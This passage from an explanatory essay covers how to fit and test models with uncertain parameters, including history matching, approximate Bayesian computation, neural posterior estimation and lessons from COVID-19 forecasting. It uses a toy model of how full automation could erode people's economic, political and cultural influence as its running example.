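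### When loose parameters matter

These results have encouraged modellers to worry less about individual parameters. *A kinetic mathematical model of comprehensive iron metabolism*, for instance, cites Gutenkunst and colleagues in support of modelling a yeast cell with many uncertain reaction rates. But Transtrum and colleagues say this works only if the predictions depend on the same stiff combinations as the data. They compare such models to interpolation, or filling in values between observations, but a forecast for full automation goes far beyond them.

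The two imaginary countries show how such a forecast can fail. Suppose full automation leaves most people dependent on state payments, so that a loss of political influence now directly reduces their economic influence. This adds a link from politics to the economy with a strength of, say, 0.03. The total gain becomes

abc/r³ + 0.03a/r²

In country A, it rises from 0.6 to 0.84 and the economic loss levels off at about 63%. In country B, it rises to 1.2 and losses keep growing. Before the change, researchers could safely ignore the value of a, because it had no effect on the economy as long as the product stayed the same. After the change, a determines whether losses level off, and a modeller who had kept only the product of the three couplings would have no value of a to put into the new formula.

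*The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) reports a related failure in the growth-factor model. Another team had picked five experiments, from more than 160,000 candidates, that should have determined all 48 parameters to within 10%. White and colleagues simulated these experiments with a more detailed 70-parameter model, which stood in for the real cell, and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results. An adequate model would have had an error score of about 7,000, but the smaller model's score was never below 96,000. The fit removed most of the huge uncertainty in the parameters, but the model lost its predictive power because the new experiments depended on details that it left out.

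That test used simulated data, but the team found a similar problem in real experiments on how cells repair their DNA after radiation. With the original 19 experiments, they estimated the model's error at 0.76 times the measurement noise. After they added experiments chosen to determine the parameters better, the estimate rose to 2.0 times the noise. The model's good fit to the original experiments had not shown that it included everything that would matter in the new ones.

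Modellers can still use some models with loose parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues put little value on predictions from a single best-fitting set of parameters, and recommend running the model with many sets that fit the data. In the loop, trying a wide range of values for a would reveal that losses might run away, but only if the modeller had thought to include the new link.

### Data that would separate the couplings

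Measuring each system separately would help most in this example. After ten years, the economic loss is 6.4% in both countries, but the political loss is 2.1% in country A and 5.3% in country B. Even a fairly crude index of political influence could detect that difference. Once researchers know a, they can divide the product abc by it to get bc. Measuring culture as well would separate b from c. *Identifiable paths and cycles in linear compartmental models* (Bortner and Meshkat, 2020) studies a class of models in which data identify the product of the rates around each loop and along each path from a disturbed system to a measured one.

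Extra measurements also help when the problem is practical. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, simulated an epidemic and found that counts of new cases alone often left very wide intervals for the incubation and recovery rates. Adding the numbers of infectious and recovered people narrowed them considerably. But narrow intervals can still miss the true value. Across all their models, 104 of 135 estimates had narrow 95% intervals, with the top less than about 26% above the bottom. For 27 of those 104, the intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time, even though the equations were correct.

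Natural experiments can replace some of these measurements if they affect one system at a time. If a court ruling takes away a known share of people's political influence and has no other direct effect, the economic response depends on bc, and researchers can divide the full product by bc to get a without measuring politics again. The arrival of Fox News in some American towns was a similar shock to culture. Automation is less useful as an experiment because it affects all three systems at once. Several different shocks are better than repetitions of one. In the growth-factor study, each of the five chosen experiments left a different combination of parameters undetermined, so together they constrained all 48.

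Comparing countries helps only if their couplings differ in ways that researchers understand. Adding countries with identical couplings would improve the estimate of the product but give no information about a. Suppose two countries are the same except that limits on campaign spending lower a by 0.01 in one of them. If a is 0.08 without the limits, they reduce the loop gain from 0.6 to 0.525, and if a is 0.20, they reduce it only to 0.57. The size of the fall would therefore reveal a, but the standard error of each country's loop gain after twenty years is about 0.18, too large to distinguish a fall of 0.075 from one of 0.03. Countries with very different laws would show larger contrasts, but they probably differ in the other links too.

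The timing of the data also matters. If researchers do not know the push from automation, a settled economic loss of 25% fits both a push of 0.01 with a loop gain of 0.6 and a push of 0.025 with no feedback. Data from before the loss settles would distinguish them, because after ten years the loss would be 6.4% with feedback and 15.8% without it.

Beer, Kuehn and Piazzola (2026), in *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation*, found the same need for early data in a simple model of plants and water in dry regions. They tried to recover both the rainfall and the plants' death rate from artificial data. They succeeded only where desert was the single stable state, and only with data from before the system settled. Where vegetation and desert were both stable, an error in one parameter could compensate for an error in the other. If human influence also has two stable states, its parameters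 may be hardest to estimate just when researchers need to know whether a loss can become permanent. Starting to measure all three systems before automation has gone far would improve their chances.

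## How can a simulation be fitted to a few broad patterns?

Researchers can fit a simulation to a few broad patterns by running it with many parameter values and keeping those whose output comes close enough to the patterns. How close the output must be depends partly on how much they think the simulation differs from the real system. In the three-system example, this judgement determines whether an observed loss is evidence of any coupling.

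### Simulations without a usable likelihood

Most statistical methods need the likelihood, which is the probability that a model with given parameter values would produce the observed data. Researchers usually can't calculate it for an agent-based model, which simulates many individuals, such as workers, firms or voters, who follow rules and affect one another, often with an element of chance. To find the probability of one unemployment figure, a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of every set of individual decisions that leads to it. If 1,000 people each make a single yes-or-no choice, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets. Platt (2019) notes in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* that modellers have derived a formula for the likelihood only in very simple cases.

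Researchers can still run the simulation and compare its output with the data, but each run may take a lot of computing time. One simulated epidemic in England takes about ten hours on 64 processor cores, according to *June*, so a method that needs a million runs is impractical. Many modellers have adjusted parameters by eye. Only 18% of 115 HIV transmission models had been formally calibrated, according to a review cited in *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation* (Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues, 2015).

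### History matching

History matching began in the oil industry, where engineers adjusted a model of a reservoir until it reproduced the reservoir's past production and pressure. Statisticians at Durham University later turned it into a search for all the parameter values that give an acceptable match. For each set of values x, they calculate an implausibility:

I(x) = |z − E(f(x))| / √(V_emulator + V_discrepancy + V_observation)

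Here z is the observed figure and E(f(x)) is the model's expected output. The three variances are for uncertainty about the model's output at inputs where nobody has run it, for the model discrepancy, and for the measurement error. If the simulation involves chance, researchers add a fourth variance for the differences between runs.

Researchers usually reject a set of values if its implausibility is above 3. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim showed that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. A set of values with an implausibility above 3 is therefore unlikely to be right, provided that the variances are correct. An implausibility below 3 means only that the researcher has no reason yet to reject the values.

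Suppose automation pushes on the economy alone, by 0.01 a year, the recovery rate is 0.10, and people's economic loss has settled at 0.135, or 13.5%. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.01. The model is simple enough to need no emulator, so the emulator variance is zero.

| Coupling strength k | Economic loss in the model | Implausibility with no discrepancy | Implausibility with a discrepancy of 0.02 |
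|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 11.1% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.03 | 13.5% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.04 | 21.4% | 7.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.045 | 37.9% | 24 | 11 |

A researcher who trusts the equations completely would conclude that the systems are coupled, with k between about 0.014 and 0.036. A researcher who thinks the equations could be wrong by about two percentage points would accept any k from 0 to 0.039, and so could not conclude that the systems are coupled. Both would reject a k of 0.045.

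A discrepancy of just over 0.6 percentage points is enough to lose that finding, because k = 0 then survives. With a discrepancy of 0.02, better measurement would not restore it, since k = 0 would have an implausibility of 1.75 even if researchers measured the loss perfectly.

### Where the allowance for model error comes from

Leaving out an allowance for model discrepancy is also a judgement, and usually a bad one. Andrianakis and colleagues point out that ignoring the discrepancy can make estimates overconfident and centre them on the wrong values. *Constraints on galaxy formation models from the galaxy stellar mass function* (2016) notes that including it also helps to prevent overfitting. But a modeller who makes the allowance too large will exclude almost no parameter values.

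For *Galaxy Formation*, Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2014) asked a cosmologist to estimate how far the known faults in a galaxy simulation could shift each output, and which outputs would be wrong together. They estimated another part of the discrepancy between the simulation and reality by running experiments on the simulation, and tested how much the results depended on the cosmologist's answers.

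Other studies have used weaker substitutes. Andrianakis and colleagues initially set the discrepancy variance at a tenth of the variance in the simulation's own output, which they call an illustrative choice. *Calibrating Agent-Based Models using Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (McCulloch, Ge and colleagues, 2022) calculates it from how much the model's error varies between parameter values. This measures how sensitive the fit is to the parameters, so a model with a large error at every parameter value could still get a small discrepancy. The paper's printed formula also omits the square root, so a cut-off of 3 excludes values beyond 1.7 standard deviations rather than 3.

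Researchers should choose the allowance before they see which parameter values survive. They can reduce it later to exclude more values, but to increase it they have to start again, because they have already discarded values the larger allowance would have kept. A forecast of full automation also needs a larger allowance than the one that suits present data, because past relationships may no longer hold.

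History matching can also reject a whole model, whereas most other calibration methods would still return a "best" parameter value. In the three-system example, no value of k makes the economic loss settle below 10%. If the observed loss were 5% and the discrepancy zero, every value of k would have an implausibility of at least 5. The researcher would then have to look for a mistake in the equations, the data or the assumed errors.

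### Emulators and repeated waves

Testing every combination of just two values for each of 17 parameters would take 131,072 runs. Researchers avoid this by building an emulator, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulation's output from a limited number of runs. It typically combines a smooth trend with a Gaussian process, which makes its predictions less certain further from the parameter values already tried. Researchers can then use the emulator to calculate the implausibility of millions of untried combinations.

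After each wave of testing, researchers discard the implausible values, run the simulation again on those that remain, build a more accurate emulator from these runs and repeat the test. Suppose a first emulator of the three-system example correctly predicts the simulation's loss for k = 0.04, but with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a discrepancy of 0.02, the implausibility is 1.4, so the researcher keeps this coupling after the first wave. If a second emulator reduces the standard deviation to 0.005, the implausibility rises to 3.5 and the researcher discards the coupling. The process can stop once the emulator's uncertainty is small compared with the other errors.

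Vernon and colleagues' simulation had 17 parameters, and one run took about 20 hours. They compared its output with the observed number of galaxies at each level of brightness. None of the 993 runs in the first wave was acceptable, but the emulators built from those runs excluded 85% of the parameter space. After four waves, 0.26% of the space remained, and a stricter test reduced this to 0.039%. Of 2,000 final runs, 306 matched the data better than anything the cosmologists had found before. The search took about 8,000 runs.

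Andrianakis and colleagues fitted a simulation of HIV and sexual partnerships in rural Uganda. It has 22 parameters, and they fitted it to 18 figures, including the share of men and women with HIV in three different years. They estimated that testing the first wave's parameter values by running the simulation would have taken about 1,000 years, but testing them with emulators took less than five minutes on a computer cluster. After nine waves, the remaining parameter space was about a hundred-billionth of its original size, and 65% of new runs using values from it fitted all 18 figures.

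Even so, the data barely constrained nine of the 22 parameters, which is the identifiability problem again. Like Gutenkunst and colleagues, Andrianakis and colleagues would therefore make predictions with many surviving sets of values and check whether they all lead to the same decision. In a follow-up, *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission*, Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2016) also emulated how much the output varied between runs, and needed 43% fewer runs.

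### Approximate Bayesian computation

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) estimates which parameter values are more likely, whereas history matching only rules values out. The researcher draws parameter values from a prior distribution, runs the simulation with them, and summarises the output in a few numbers, such as an average and a trend. If these numbers are within a chosen tolerance of the same summaries of the real data, the researcher keeps the parameter values. After many repetitions, the distribution of the kept values approximates the posterior.

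In the three-system example, suppose every coupling k between 0 and 0.05 is equally likely beforehand. With a tolerance of one percentage point around 13.5%, the researcher keeps values of k between about 0.027 and 0.032. These are 11% of the draws, so collecting 1,000 of them takes about 9,300 runs. With a tolerance of four points, the researcher keeps about three quarters of the draws, including k = 0. A wide tolerance saves runs but, like a large discrepancy, can hide the coupling. If the researcher widens the tolerance only to save computing time, the wider range of k doesn't reflect real doubt about the model.

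McCulloch and colleagues used history matching to narrow the search before applying ABC. One of their test models simulates birds that leave their group to look for a vacant territory. Its two unknown parameters are the probabilities that a bird goes scouting and that it survives the trip. McCulloch's team needed 3,185 runs, whereas an earlier team using ABC alone had needed over 11,000 for similar results. In tests on artificial data with known parameter values, history matching kept the true values in 90 of 91 cases. Those tests had no model discrepancy, because the same model produced the data.

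Most economists who calibrate agent-based models choose the parameter values that minimise some measure of distance between simulated and real data. Platt used artificial data to compare three such measures with a Bayesian method that estimates the likelihood from simulated output. In seven tests on simple models, the Bayesian method came closest to the true values five times. Platt's summary suggests it lost only once, because Platt attributes the other loss to the rival's lucky starting point. That explanation is plausible, since the same distance measure did far worse with a different search algorithm.

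Platt then tried the Bayesian method on a model of the British housing market with about 100 parameters. It worked well when only four parameters were unknown. When 19 were unknown, its estimates of 11 were off by no more than 15% of the range searched, but the other eight were off by more, five of them by over 35%. Platt used only one of the model's output series, and using more might have helped. But the model in this test was exactly right, and no model of a real housing market would be.

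### Neural networks that learn to calibrate

ABC discards most of its runs, and the researcher has to choose the summaries and a distance measure. Neural posterior estimation uses every run to train a neural network. The researcher draws parameter values from the prior, runs the simulation, and trains the network to predict a probability distribution for the parameters from the output. The network's score improves as it gives more probability to the values that produced each output. The researcher then feeds in the real data and gets an approximate posterior.

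Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a simulated ball in *Simulation-Based Inference*. They trained a network on 1,000 throws at different angles, with random tailwinds. For a throw of 13 metres, it gave two ranges of likely angles, one low and one high, because both can produce that distance. A search for the single best angle would have missed one of them. The trained network can also estimate the likely angles for a new distance without further simulation.

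*Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a simulation of automation in the United States. Workers in 464 occupations lose jobs, look for vacancies and move between occupations, and an automation shock arrives after 30 years. The three estimated parameters were the rate at which workers lose their jobs, the rate at which vacancies open, and the probability that a worker stays in the same occupation. In a smaller version with ten occupations, a network that learned its own summaries gave sharper estimates than one that used ten standard statistics, such as the mean and variance.

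No real data exist for such a shock, so Lopes Alves and colleagues generated the "observed" data with the model itself. Their network recovered the three parameter values they had put in. This shows that they could estimate those parameters if the model were correct and someone had recorded the whole transition, but it isn't evidence about how the American labour market will respond to AI.

Deistler and colleagues warn that these networks can give severely distorted results if no parameter values make the simulation produce output like the real data. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, studied a related case, in which researchers train a network on one version of a simulation and then need it for another. Retraining the networks with a limited number of new runs often helped, but none of their four methods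 was consistently the most accurate. Retraining also requires a simulation of the new conditions, so it could not correct for changes under full automation that nobody has modelled. The amount of computing needed also remains a limit. *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models* (2026) explores replacing some of the simulated training data with artificially generated data.

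### Asking for several patterns at once

A model can match one pattern for the wrong reason. In the three-system example, a coupling of k = 0.055 is above the critical value, so the economic loss never settles. But the loss passes 13.5% after about 25 years, and a researcher who looked only at that figure might accept k = 0.03. The researcher could catch the mistake by checking the loss's growth, which is still about 0.4 percentage points a year at that point.

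*Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) proposes a strategy developed from work in ecology. Modellers look for several patterns at different scales, such as the individual and the whole population, and require the model to reproduce all of them. They use the patterns to build the model as well as to calibrate it, and they remove or change parts that the patterns do not require. Each pattern can be loose, as long as the patterns rule out different mistakes.

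The bird model had to match three patterns: the average number of birds, how much that number varied, and the average number of territories without a dominant bird. Together they narrowed the range for the probability of surviving a scouting trip from 0.95–1 to about 0.96–0.99. But history matching could not narrow the range for the probability of going scouting, because a pattern helps to estimate a parameter only if the pattern changes when the parameter does.

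Suppose researchers also find that people have lost 6% of their political influence, with the same errors as before. If k is 0, the model predicts no political loss, which gives an implausibility of 2.7. The economic figure gave 1.6, so neither pattern alone excludes k = 0. But if the errors in the two figures are independent, researchers can add the squares of the two implausibilities. The total is 9.65, just above 9.21, the 99% cut-off from a chi-squared distribution, so the two patterns together exclude k = 0.

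Independence is a strong assumption here, since something missing from the model, such as a recession, could raise both losses. If the two discrepancies have a correlation of 0.5, the combined figure falls to about 7.5 and k = 0 is not ruled out. This is why Vernon and colleagues asked their cosmologist which outputs would be wrong together.

### Different models that fit the same patterns

The most serious objection is that models with different rules of behaviour can reproduce the same broad patterns, so matching those patterns gives little reason to prefer one model's rules over another's. Platt notes that a very large number of economic models with widely varying rules produce similar patterns, such as occasional extreme price changes.

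The two observed losses also fit more than one model. A coupling of 0.03 gives an economic loss of 13.5% and a political loss of about 6%. So does a model with no coupling in which automation pushes on the economy by 0.0135 a year and on politics by 0.006. But if a government ended the push on the economy, people would eventually regain all their political influence in the coupled model, while the political loss would stay at 6% in the uncoupled one.

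Data from before the losses settled could again distinguish the case with coupling from the one without. After ten years, the political loss is 3.8% without coupling and 0.9% with it. An index with an error of half a percentage point could detect that difference, but a discrepancy of two percentage points would hide it.

Researchers can also compare rival models formally. *Calibration and evaluation of individual-based models using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) used ABC to compare a detailed model of earthworms with a simpler one that left out their movement and much of how they use energy. It found that the model needed the energy component to fit the data well. The same approach could test whether a model of disempowerment needs a link from culture to politics, but it can compare only models that somebody has written.

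## What happened when epidemic models met COVID-19?

In early 2020, epidemic models were useful to governments as a warning about COVID-19 but much less reliable as forecasts of deaths. Modellers had little data from their own countries, so they borrowed parameters from China and from earlier influenza pandemics. Anyone modelling full automation would also have to borrow parameters, but epidemiologists began to see within weeks how well theirs worked.

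### Imperial College's Report 9

Imperial College London published the best-known projections on 16 March 2020 in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The team adapted a simulation they had built to plan for an influenza pandemic, in which people live in households, go to school or work, and infect one another through contact. They set the basic reproduction number, R₀, at 2.4 based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values between 2.0 and 2.6.

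They estimated the fatality rate by adjusting an analysis of Chinese cases to the ages of the British population. The estimate was that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a 95% range of 0.4% to 1.4%. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* points out that the analysis was a preprint from the same team, and that its data included 2,946 deaths in China, as well as data on people on six flights and a cruise ship.

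The team assumed twice as many contacts in schools as elsewhere because this reproduced children's infection rates in past influenza pandemics. They also had to guess how people would respond to rules. For example, they assumed that half of households would comply with quarantine, and that general social distancing would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75%.

The table shows projected deaths in Great Britain over two years. The four measures are isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households, social distancing for everyone, and closing schools and universities. Distancing and closures start when weekly intensive care admissions for COVID-19 pass a trigger, and stop when admissions fall to a quarter of that level.

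| R₀ | No measures | Four measures, trigger of 60 | Four measures, trigger of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 5,600 | 26,000 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 6,900 | 31,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 8,700 | 39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 12,000 | 48,000 |

A milder policy of isolation, household quarantine and distancing for people over 70 would roughly halve deaths, but patients would still need at least eight times the available intensive-care beds. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that governments had to suppress the epidemic. That conclusion was safer than any figure in the table, because no value of R₀ they tried came close to eliminating the shortage. The death tolls under suppression were much more sensitive to R₀. Raising it from 2.0 to 2.6 increases projected deaths by a third if no measures are taken, but more than doubles them with four measures and the lower trigger.

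The 510,000 figure is a conditional projection of deaths if the government took no measures and people didn't change their behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues called this unlikely, and Britain locked down a week later, so comparing the figure with actual deaths doesn't test the model. We can't simply score the other columns against actual deaths either. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) note in *The effect of school closures on COVID mortality* that the team had not specifically modelled the lockdown Britain adopted.

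A fairer test is to rerun the model with the measures that governments actually took. Rice and colleagues did this with CovidSim, a later public version of the code, and found that an R₀ between 3 and 3.5, above the range in the table, fitted British deaths best. They acknowledge that changing other parameters might also have fitted the deaths. They chose R₀ after seeing the deaths, so although the model could describe the first wave, the good fit doesn't show that it would have predicted it.

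Some conditions can reverse the apparent effect of a policy. In *Report 9*, the milder policy reduced total deaths by 49%, but by only 29% when school and university closures were added. Rice and colleagues explain that the closures left more people without immunity when the measures ended, so a larger second wave reached older people. This result depends on lifting the measures after a few months without a vaccine. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* modelled the effect of closures in 74 countries from 2020 to 2022, and its central estimates range from 73% fewer deaths in Thailand to 7% more in the United Kingdom.

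### What early growth could not show

The speed at which cases grow does not by itself determine R₀. It also depends on D, the average number of days that people stay infectious. Rearranging Brouwer's formula for the daily growth rate of a simple outbreak, g, gives

R₀ = 1 + g × D

If cases double every five days, g is (ln 2)/5, or about 0.139 a day. The table shows two diseases that would produce this growth.

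| | Infectious for 5 days | Infectious for 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Herd-immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R₀ | 41% | 58% |
| Reproduction number if people halve their contacts | 0.85 | 1.2 |

The herd-immunity threshold is the share of people who must be immune before cases start to fall. It is also the share of contacts people would have to give up to stop growth without immunity. Halving contacts would therefore end the first epidemic but not the second, even though their early case counts are identical.

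Epidemiologists can separate the two by tracing who infected whom and when. Ferguson and colleagues used an average of 6.5 days between a person being infected and infecting someone else. But early estimates of the virus's characteristics varied, which is why *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* reached the conclusion in its title. The growth rate was also uncertain. Rice and colleagues cite a doubling time of around three days in Britain in early March, which would raise R₀ in the second column from 2.4 to 3.3.

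The three-system example has the same ambiguity. Without a push from automation, the average loss grows at a rate of 2k − r. Growth of 1% a year fits a recovery rate r of 0.10 with a coupling k of 0.055, but it also fits a recovery rate of 0.02 with a coupling of 0.015. The loop gain is 1.1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. To stop the growth, a government would have to weaken the coupling by about 9% in the first case and by a third in the second.

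### How uncertain was the simulation?

*Report 9* gave a single death toll for each combination of policy, trigger and R₀. Other researchers later tested how much uncertainty in the rest of CovidSim's 940 inputs could change those figures. After preliminary tests, they varied 19 inputs and ran the code 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Three inputs accounted for between half and two thirds of the variation in deaths. One was the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The other two, the delay before people with symptoms isolated and the effectiveness of social distancing, describe human behaviour and policy.

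*Report 9* gives 8,700 deaths in one scenario. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and a few unlikely runs gave five or six times as many. The relative uncertainty in deaths was about three times the uncertainty in the inputs. In the other scenario, which had a higher R₀ and later triggers, it was twice the uncertainty in the inputs.

Even so, neither range matched the actual British deaths well, and in the first scenario the simulated deaths were clearly too low. The simulated epidemic took off too slowly. The researchers had held R₀ and the triggers fixed within each scenario, so the ranges left out some of the most important uncertainty and could miss the actual deaths despite being wide and based on thousands of runs.

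### Forecasts without a mechanism

*Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains that most transmission models at the time could not account for people's reactions or predict when deaths would peak. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington instead fitted a curve to daily deaths in places the virus had reached earlier, and assumed that deaths elsewhere would rise and fall in a similar way after social distancing began. Its first forecast for the United States, as reported in Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020), was that daily deaths would peak at 2,271 on 15 April and total deaths would reach 81,114 by August.

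In *Caution Warranted*, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) objected that few places had yet been through a whole wave. The most complete curve came from Hubei, the province around Wuhan, and China had imposed stricter rules than most countries. The forecasts were also unstable. IHME's estimate of total deaths in New York rose from 10,243 to 15,546 in three days.

Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) checked IHME's next-day forecasts in *Learning as We Go*. The actual figures should have fallen outside the 95% intervals in about 5% of states, but they did in 51% to 76% of states over the first four days. In April the figures for most states fell inside, largely because IHME had made the intervals much wider, while its central forecasts were no more accurate. A major revision in early May narrowed the intervals again, and only 45% of states had figures inside them on the first day.

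IHME's defenders reply that these were conditional projections too. The March forecast assumed that every state would order people to stay at home by 2 April, according to Quartz's *What the IHME Covid-19 model can and can't tell the US*. This is a reasonable defence of the August total, but not of the next-day forecasts, because people who die tomorrow usually caught the virus weeks ago, too early for a decision made today to prevent it.

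### Did lockdowns cause the fall in infections?

By the summer of 2020, researchers had data on what happened after governments acted, but they still disagreed about the effects. In *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) set out a model for inferring past infections from reported deaths. They then applied it to 11 European countries in *Nature*. *The coronavirus response* quotes their main findings that lockdown reduced transmission by 81% and that all the measures together prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May. The Belgian state reportedly cited the study in court to justify its policy.

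The 81% depends on how the model lets transmission change. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020) explains that the model's reproduction number could change only in a step on the date of a new measure, and that the statistical method favoured a few large steps over several small ones. When the paper let the number change smoothly instead, the British results agreed with its own finding that infections were probably falling before lockdown began. Other critics applied a model that the Imperial team had used for American states to the European data. That model fitted the data better, and its estimates showed little or no effect from lockdown.

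An invented example shows why the data are consistent with both answers. Suppose the reproduction number falls from 3.5 to 0.7 within two weeks. Lockdown alone might have cut it by 80%, or earlier measures and people's own caution might have cut it by 75%, to 0.875, and lockdown might then have cut that by 20%. These explanations are hard to tell apart because deaths occur weeks after infection and with varying delays. As with the couplings in a loop, the data determine the combined effect much better than its parts. Flaxman and colleagues said they could not identify the separate effects of the other measures, but they did not accept the same limit for lockdown.

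In *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), Flaxman replied to a later critical study that after so many second and third lockdowns their effects were "clearly visible with the naked eye", for example in Ireland. Repetition makes a chance coincidence less likely, but it can't separate the effect of lockdowns from that of voluntary caution if both follow every surge in cases. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* found such voluntary changes in behaviour in American data. Methods that compared places with and without a measure generally estimated smaller effects than methods that did not.

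More varied data also helped. In *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, Brauner and colleagues used data from 41 countries. They found that closing schools and universities, closing high-exposure businesses and limiting gatherings to fewer than ten people each did more than stay-at-home orders, which had a modest effect. In *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025) still estimated the combined effect of sets of measures rather than the effect of each one. They cited interactions between measures, growing immunity, new variants and the seasons as reasons.

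There is therefore strong evidence that policy and caution together had a large effect, but it doesn't establish precisely how much of that effect was due to lockdown. The 3.1 million estimate compares reality with a world in which the virus kept spreading at its initial rate, so it counts the effect of precautions that people would have taken anyway as an effect of government policy.

### The ensemble

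Short-term forecasts improved when researchers combined many models. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions from dozens of teams and merged them into one forecast, called an ensemble. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored the ensemble and 27 other models over 79 weeks on their forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead.

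The ensemble's error was 39% lower than that of a baseline forecast that deaths would stay at the previous week's level. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was rarely among the worst. Nine of the 27 models compared with the baseline did no better than it.

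The forecasts were least accurate when good ones would have been most valuable. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and in some waves the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Accuracy also fell quickly as models forecast further ahead. Across models, errors were about 76% larger at four weeks than at one week. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors at that range were three to four times as large as at one week.

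### People reacted to the epidemic and to the forecasts

Behaviour is a large part of the reason. Only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. To see how much this can matter, suppose R₀ is 2.4, nobody is immune yet, and people cut their contacts by 10% for every 100 deaths a day. Growth stops when they have cut contacts by 58%, which happens at about 580 deaths a day. If R₀ is 3.5, it stops at about 710. But if people react half as strongly, deaths reach almost 1,200 a day even with the lower R₀. In this example, a large error in R₀ matters less than an error in how strongly people respond. Real reactions lag behind infections, so deaths would overshoot these levels before falling.

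Forecasts can also change behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had informed policy in Britain and other countries, and White House briefings repeatedly cited IHME's forecasts. If a frightening forecast persuades people to stay at home, it will look wrong afterwards, while a reassuring one may encourage them to go out. Cramer and colleagues list this feedback among the main difficulties of predicting an epidemic. Jedlička's argument that people will react to AI before its full effects arrive relies on the same mechanism.

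### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Modellers of automation can copy some of this practice. If they record what each projection assumes about policy and public reaction, others can later rerun the model with what really happened, as Rice and colleagues did. They can also combine rival models, although this can't correct an error that all the models share. The disputes over lockdown are a reason to collect data on voluntary behaviour separately from data on laws, because a country's response to automation will include both.

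But epidemiologists had three advantages. First, they agreed that the virus passes between people in contact, and argued mainly about rates. Researchers have no comparable agreement on how influence passes from the economy to politics. Second, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks. Ferguson and colleagues knew that infections had rebounded in American cities in 1918 after officials lifted restrictions, and they correctly warned of a second wave. Third, epidemiologists had daily counts of deaths. Those counts had serious faults, such as Italy's omission of deaths outside hospital, but a death, unlike a point of political influence, means the same thing in every country.

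Epidemics also move fast enough for modellers to learn from their mistakes. With 6.5 days between infections, the Forecast Hub's 79 weeks covered about 85 rounds of transmission. In the three-system example, a loss lasts ten years on average, so one round of feedback takes about a decade. A similar hub for automation could score yearly forecasts of the labour share or political donations, but testing a forecast of how losses in one system feed back to it through the others would take decades.

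## Which unknown parameters matter most?

Even when researchers can't measure every parameter, they can use sensitivity analysis to find which ones their results depend on most. The method divides the uncertainty in a model's output among its inputs. The CovidSim study traced at least half of the variation in predicted deaths to three of 19 inputs. Modellers of full automation could use a similar ranking to decide what to measure first and which inputs to leave at a rough value.

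### Changing one parameter at a time

The usual method is to set every input to its best estimate, then move one of them up and down while the others stay fixed. The result depends on the starting point. In the three-system example, coupling multiplies a shared disturbance by 1/(1 − G), where G = 2k/r is the loop gain. A small percentage rise in k raises this amplification by G/(1 − G) times as much. A 1% rise therefore adds about 1.5% at a loop gain of 0.6 and about 9% at 0.9. (The exact figure at 0.9 is 9.9%, because the sensitivity increases even within that 1%.)

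The method also doesn't measure what happens when two inputs change together. Suppose the best estimates are k = 0.03 and r = 0.10, but k could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.045 and r from 0.07 to 0.13.

| Coupling strength k | Recovery rate r | Loop gain | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 7 |
| 0.045 | 0.07 | 1.29 | losses run away |

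If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, the chance of a runaway loss is one in 18, but a modeller who changed only one input at a time would never see such a loss.

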